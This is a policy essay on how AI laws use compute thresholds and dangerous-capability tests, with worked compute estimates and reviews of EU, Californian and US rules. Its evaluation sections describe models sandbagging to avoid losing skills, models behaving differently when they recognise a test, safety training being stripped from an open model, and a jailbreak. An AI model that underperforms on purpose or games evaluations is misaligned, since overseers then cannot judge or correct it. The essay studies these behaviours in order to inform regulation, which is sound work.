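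Each step in this argument is less certain than the one before. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model could help design a virus. Even a model that could help might never reach anyone who wanted to design one. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute a crude proxy for ability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

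They favor it anyway because it is practical. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, as Bommasani and colleagues also point out. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model, because it knows how many chips it supplied and for how long. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. The European Commission estimates that a training run at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

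A company can stop calling its chatbot a companion without changing what the chatbot does, but if it cuts training compute to stay below a threshold, it will normally get a weaker model. That is roughly what the law is meant to achieve. Heim and Koessler say this trade-off holds for a given architecture and training method. Better methods let a company use less compute without losing ability, but Heim and Koessler expected such methods to arrive gradually and didn't count them as evasion.

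All this supports a limited role for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them to choose which models to look at and to make companies study the risks. They think the safeguards should then depend on tests of the model itself. In their view, a law can impose some precautions at the threshold if companies can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

### What the EU, California and New York require

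The EU has two compute thresholds, and the lower one helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

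The upper line is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities," which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that follow:

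- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

Providers of open-source models escape some of the ordinary documentation duties, but they lose that exemption above 10^25.

A provider may contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold based on its capabilities. It has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026, though providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

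California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Both laws use this number in defining a frontier model, so a developer can't escape them by showing that its model is weak or harmless. SB 53's reporting duties apply to every developer above the compute threshold, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold for its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

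The revenue test spares a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has few customers, even though its low revenue doesn't make the model any safer. Some critics would regulate the company instead of the model, which would require a different trigger.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

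C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that are active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much work, which adds four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on.

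Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure. Llama's training compute is therefore nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

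DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, is larger in one sense, with 671 billion parameters. But it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the EU presumes the model to pose systemic risk.

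The formula also shows where the EU's lower threshold comes from. The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. With N at one billion, C reaches 10^23 when D is about 17 trillion tokens, close to the number Meta used for Llama.

Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would need about 53,000 of these chips for one week, or about 4,400 for 12 weeks, if they always ran at full speed. In practice they don't, so a developer needs more chips or more time. A cloud company could do this calculation from its own billing records, though whether regulators can rely on such checks is a question of enforcement.

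Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 2026 open-weight model, V4-Pro, used 9.7 × 10^24 operations in training, 3% below the EU's threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all the computation a developer uses to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run, because a developer may fine-tune a model many times and measuring it again after each round would be impractical.

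Heim and Koessler also thought the exact method of counting compute was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a company whose training compute passes the threshold quickly. DeepSeek's grew more slowly, roughly tripling between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026, which put it almost exactly at the threshold.

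### How closely compute matches test scores

Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing that score with estimated training compute gives a rough check on how well compute tracks capability.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in estimate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.6 |
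| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |

The two OpenAI models came out in the same week, and their scores are consistent with scaling laws. GPT-5 used perhaps 13 times as much compute as the other model and scored more than nine points higher. Compute tracks scores much less closely across companies and years. Kimi K2.5 came out 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored well above it with less than a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used by far the most compute of the six models but has only the fourth-highest score.

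If these estimates are right, the EU threshold covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet but misses two models that score higher, and the American threshold covers only Grok 4. But the estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" figure is accurate to within a factor of three, a "likely" one to within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one to within a factor of thirty. GPT-5 could well be above 10^26, and V4-Pro could be above or below 10^25. The scores are also uncertain, and the ranges for the top four models overlap so much that their order means little.

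The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 161 in mid-2026, far above any model in the table. Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for either. Where developers don't publish enough to calculate compute, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated it from a model's test results. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This suggests that ability and compute are still correlated among models of a similar age, but the error is large for a law that treats 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 differently.

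### Why a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, for example by cleaning their training data or improving the model's architecture. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to more capability each year.

Suppose that training efficiency triples every year. A level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At that point, a developer could match a model that California's law barely covers today with only a tenth of the law's compute threshold. The same fall would take 3.3 years if efficiency only doubled each year, and 1.4 years if it grew fivefold.

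*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) found that the cost of running models to reach a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This cost can fall because chips get cheaper, companies cut their prices or a smaller model can now do the job. A price cut doesn't change how a model was trained, so there is no basis for replacing the 3 in the equation with 13 and concluding that the threshold loses a factor of ten in under 11 months.

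Efficiency is improving, but the largest developers also keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4 in March 2023, at roughly 2.1 × 10^25. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, is about 50 times the threshold.

Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on the law's purpose. The EU wants to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects "the state of the art." For that purpose the threshold is too low, because a company that trained a model with GPT-4's compute today would still have to notify the Commission and argue that the model isn't at the frontier, which is already common knowledge.

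California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help cause such an incident now, a model trained with 10^25 may be able to do so in two or three years. Other companies' progress doesn't make the smaller model safer, so on this view the compute threshold should fall over time.

Heim and Koessler also say regulators should raise the threshold if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if it begins to cover many small firms that can't afford to comply. How far regulators should raise or lower it depends partly on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. For example, a hospital network that has patched its software can tolerate a more capable hacking model than one that hasn't.

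Regulators could slow the drift by adjusting for efficiency. Effective compute multiplies the operations in a training run by how much more each operation achieves than one did in a reference year. If efficiency had tripled every year since 2023, a run of 10^25 operations in 2026 would count as 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Efficiency gains differ from task to task, and companies keep many of their methods secret. An effective-compute figure would therefore be easier to dispute than a count of operations.

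### Ability that training compute leaves out

Even as efficiency improves, more compute still produces more capability at any given time, but some newer methods weaken this relationship between compute and capability.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on answers or worked solutions written by a stronger one, the teacher. The smaller model picks up much of the teacher's skill without repeating the long training that produced it. The threshold may miss this, as a rough calculation shows. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it doesn't need the backward pass used in training. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters could therefore write a trillion tokens for about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate such data, but on a natural reading it does not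 count the computation another company used to train the teacher.

Reinforcement learning adds capability after pre-training. The developer gives the model problems with answers that software can check, such as code that has to pass a test, and lets it try many times. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating these attempts, and the usual 6ND estimate misses it because D counts only the tokens in the original training data. Scaling laws describe pre-training, so they don't predict how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning will add.

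Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators could ignore the stages after pre-training because they were small, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers have since invested much more in reinforcement learning, so that argument is now weaker. Counting the extra operations, as the EU and California do, only partly solves the problem, because a stage that adds a few percent to the count may add far more to what the model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

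The EU's treatment of modified models leaves a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations. A company could use more compute to modify Llama than the EU's threshold for systemic risk and still not take on a provider's duties.

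The third method uses computation after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, try a problem a hundred times and keep the best result, or work for hours as an agent with tools. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the main compute thresholds count this computation. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that compensates by using more computation when it answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but because of this effect Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, from its test scores.

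Extra computation at the time of use is particularly hard to regulate with a law about training. The developer can report its training compute at release, and that figure won't change. But how much compute the model uses afterward depends on whoever runs it, and with an open-weight model that may be somebody the developer has never heard of. The extra computation costs money each time, which offers some protection, because a criminal who needs a model to make a thousand attempts has to pay for them all. The 13-fold annual fall in cost matters here because it weakens that protection every year.

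These methods are also relevant to Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to get around. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use more computation when the model runs. A company might do any of these for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator couldn't assume that a developer just under the threshold was trying to evade the law.

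### Hooker's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments were wrong to rely on compute thresholds. As Ansari describes her view, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't consistently mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore improvements made to a model's performance after training. She warned that the thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

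Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified some real problems but had misjudged the purpose of a threshold. If crossing the threshold only prompts a closer look, a mistake does little harm. The developer of a harmless model has to notify a regulator and run some tests, but may not have to do anything more. A legislature that wanted to use a threshold alone to ban models or impose expensive safeguards would need a much better proxy than compute.

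The reply deals well with harmless models above the compute threshold, since a closer look can clear them. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines a model further once the filter has let it through.

This weakness mattered less in 2024, when reaching the frontier took so much compute that a model well below the threshold was probably well below the frontier too. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that a developer can now train a model with compute near or below the EU's threshold and be only a few months behind models that used several times as much. Hooker's prediction has therefore proved more accurate than the reply to it.

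Her objection is less convincing as a reason to abolish thresholds, because test results and user numbers come too late to replace them. Compute is still the only early signal that is easy to collect, and even Ansari, who thinks thresholds are insufficient, would keep them as a first screen. The sensible response is to keep the threshold, revise it often and give regulators another way to cover models it misses. The EU can do this by designating models based on their abilities, but SB 53 provides no other route.

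The reply also depends on the duties above the threshold being light, but in the EU they go beyond notification and testing. Providers must reduce systemic risks and secure their models against theft from the start. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if regulators can lift them later, and the Commission's power to accept a provider's counterarguments roughly meets that condition. Pausing the duties while the Commission decides would meet it better, but would also give the developer of a dangerous model a strong reason to prolong the argument.

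### How many models are above the line

As of June 2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach around 70 by December 2026, though the real number may well be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

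The list includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, which were released in 2023 and are far behind the current frontier. It also includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Video generators can cause serious harm, which deepfake laws address, but they can't write computer viruses. In an early set of answers about the Act, the Commission said that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. The list now includes companies from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

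*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Epoch AI estimates put two models from the Paris company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold, which helps to explain the French interest. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

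The Commission has moved slowly. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) called the threshold outdated and reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, the article reported. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

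Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have made the 2025 list much shorter. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. The higher threshold would no longer cover Mistral's models, the models from 2023 or, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is close to the current threshold, would be a factor of ten below the new one. The Commission would then have to rely much more on its power to designate models individually.

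A higher threshold would not stay selective for long either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible totals from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, just as its threshold begins to have the same problem as the EU's. California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, although only the legislature can change the threshold.

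## Can tests for dangerous abilities serve as a legal trigger?

A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing. It would then cover an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold misses, and leave out a large model that can't do anything dangerous. Companies and governments already run such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, and companies base safety decisions on them. But a high score is much stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, while a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or enough attempts. Using these tests to impose legal duties is therefore safer than using them to grant exemptions.

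### From a harm to a duty

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent attacks on water utilities. It first has to say which ability would make such attacks more likely. "Skill at hacking" is too broad, because the people who protect utilities need it too. A better definition might be the ability to break into a defended network and take control of a machine on it without an expert's help.

Evaluators can't test dangerous abilities on a working water plant, so they build a stand-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a common type of stand-in, the capture-the-flag challenge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag," from a simulated network. The institute ran the test 43 times without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public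 models, because a refusal wouldn't show whether the model could do the task.

Someone then has to set a pass mark, such as capturing the flag in 10% of attempts. The law also has to specify what the developer must do if a model reaches that mark, which might be to notify a regulator, protect the model against theft or delay its release.

A little arithmetic shows why a low score is weak evidence. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of capturing the flag on each attempt. It would fail all 43 attempts about 4% of the time, so a perfect record of failure doesn't quite rule such a model out. But if a criminal gave the same model 30 tries at a similar target, it would probably succeed at least once:

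1 − 0.93^30 ≈ 0.89

The calculation assumes that each try is independent and equally hard. A test can also exaggerate the danger, because simulated networks often have nobody watching for intruders. A model that reaches its target in a simulation might still get caught at a real utility.

How much these errors matter depends on the duty that a high score triggers. If a high score only requires the developer to notify a regulator and run more tests, a false alarm does little harm. If it bars the developer from releasing the model, the developer will contest the details of the test, and the legislature will need much better evidence that the score predicts harm.

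A developer can test a model only once it exists, and may then use it internally for months before releasing it. A duty that begins at release could therefore come too late to prevent theft or an accident inside the company.

### How a score becomes a decision

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the tests it covers is Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 tries, and by that measure Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them.

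That score could not trigger a formal change in safeguards, because Anthropic's safety policy set no threshold for cybersecurity. The company concluded that its tests had become too easy to track further progress, and planned harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse. If a law had relied on the same test, lawmakers would have had to either let it cover every strong model from then on or find a new test.

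Anthropic had a capability threshold for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring such weapons scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards without confirming that it had. A statute could likewise impose duties unless the developer can show that a model lacks the dangerous ability.

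The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cybersecurity. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Critical models need safeguards even during development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #181*, OpenAI put its Astra model in the Critical category in August 2026 but still planned to release it widely. The classification required OpenAI to take precautions but did not ban the model.

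### What EU law requires

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, puts a model in the systemic-risk category if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Training compute only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

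An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider when designating a model, including its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act, which tools it can use and how many users it has. The Commission can presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it. Designation therefore depends partly on reach, so a moderately capable model could qualify if half of Europe's companies relied on it.

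The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. So far the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation of any model below the compute threshold. It could make such designations easier by adopting official benchmarks, which Article 51 allows. Without them, a company could dispute both the choice of test and the meaning of its model's score.

The Commission has ways to get evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

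The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers what happens after classification. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

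For each risk, signatories to the code generally have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and decide which tiers are acceptable. Signatories choose the numbers themselves.

Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the four to set a pass mark for. Researchers can measure how far a message shifts people's opinions, as Gallegos and colleagues did, but a sound argument for a good policy also shifts opinions. A test would have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, perhaps by measuring whether people come to believe false claims.

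### What California removed

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 came closer to a capability trigger than the law that passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the bill, amendments would have required developers to publish capability thresholds, publicly disclose when a model exceeded them, and document their response. Developers would still have chosen the thresholds themselves, because the bill didn't prescribe a standard for them.

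By September the legislature had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis of *SB 53* (2025).

| | July 2025, with committee amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Developers publish them and disclose when a model exceeds them | Large developers describe how they define and assess them |
| Test results | Results of risk assessments | Summaries of assessments and results |
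| Cyberattacks | The ability to conduct or assist in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The July draft also had a separate definition of "dangerous capability." The September version folded it into the definition of catastrophic risk and changed the wording on cyberattacks. A model that coaches a human hacker through an attack would have met the July definition, but it falls outside the September wording because a person is directing the attack. Both versions cover expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons.

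A developer's own thresholds have some legal force under SB 53, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promised to withhold any model that passes a certain biology test until it had added filters, then released one without them, it would break the law. However, it could change the promise beforehand, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

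Companies change their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

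Amodei has a point, since a threshold tied to an obsolete test is useless. But a law that holds companies to whatever they promise also rewards them for promising less. California could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as the July draft's duty to disclose when a model exceeds a threshold.

### Washington's unpublished framework

The US government tests AI models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The testing began in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily started giving the government access to their models. The James Madison Institute, which opposes licensing, thinks this voluntary arrangement could be enough if companies shared models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release.

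President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 added a trigger based on cyber ability. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency had to work out the framework for early access. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it.

By then the government had already restricted two models by other means. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone and restored them on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted after Amazon told it about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and did not rely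 on any formal test or agreed threshold. If so, the government was responding to weak safeguards as much as to a dangerous ability.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. A wider launch followed after the administration approved it in July.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a license, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would be reluctant to refuse the government's next request. Officials can then decide when a model comes out and who gets it first, though Congress has passed no law authorizing this.

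The administration can reply that its order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement and that OpenAI agreed to wait. Just Security argues that the government couldn't lawfully have required a permit without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. The pressure may matter because a court has nothing to review when a company cooperates voluntarily. Two cases are too few to prove that a system exists, but Conner is right that the companies now have good reason to treat government approval as necessary.

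Secret criteria are a bigger defect in a capability trigger than the lack of a formal license. Conner notes that nobody outside the process can tell which models the framework covers. Companies therefore can't plan for the threshold, and the public can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. The government could still publish the abilities it tests for, the pass mark and a way to appeal, just as schools publish their grading rules without publishing next year's exam.

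### What a low score can hide

A model's score depends on the tools and time evaluators give it. The same model may fail a task when it has to answer immediately but succeed with a web browser, a code editor and a day to work. The tasks also have to be long enough to challenge current models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, describes a benchmark called MirrorCode in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. Tests on that scale are expensive, and a developer in a hurry may prefer a shorter test that its model is more likely to fail.

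A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. If it behaves better than usual, evaluators will overestimate how safe it is. METR (2026) warned in March that this could weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among the limitations of its own case. If the model deliberately performs worse on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, evaluators will underestimate its ability.

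Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, showed in 2024 how a threshold could cause sandbagging. It let models find a document stating that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50% on a test. Some models then got answers wrong on purpose. The scenario was artificial and the models are now old, but a legal threshold would create the same kind of incentive for any model that acts to stay in use.

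Evaluators can look for sandbagging by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps, or by comparing its test results with its performance in ordinary use. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but acknowledges that they might be stronger than it believes.

Even an accurate test of a model may not hold for modified copies of it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that evaluating an open-weight model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. This is a strong objection to tests that count a refusal as a sign of safety, but a weaker one to tests of underlying ability, where evaluators have already removed the safeguards as an attacker would. Someone can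 still add new skills or better tools later, so a regulator would need the power to require retesting after release.

### Judging whether a model has crossed the line

It can be hard to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research. If AI could do most of the work of building better AI, progress might outpace safety testing. Anthropic tries to detect this ability before it becomes dangerous.

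For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report, including METR's own tests of the model.

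By August 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests were no longer informative, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

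METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data when it reached this conclusion, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. A judge deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold would have no better basis for an answer.

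Tests of what a model might choose to do are even less settled. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

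The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The finding is awkward for regulation because, if limited ability is the main reason to think the models are safe, that reason gets weaker with each more capable model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that a model would try to escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Her argument applies less to cybersecurity and biology, where evaluators can at least see whether a model completed the task.

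Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide which category a model belongs in. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody checks their work. Regulators have legal authority but are slow and rely on coarse measures. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. This body could also stop a company from choosing an easy pass mark, but METR's experience suggests that it would need a legal right to see internal evidence and to publish its conclusions without the company's permission.

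Capability tests are still useful to legislators, but their limits suggest that legal duties should begin when a competent evaluator can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis. Ruling out an ability is easier than proving that a model definitely has it, and this trigger gives developers a reason to build better tests. The main drawback is that some harmless models will face extra duties until somebody shows that they are harmless.

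### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general measure on November 30, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

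Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and the lowest possible perplexity is 1.

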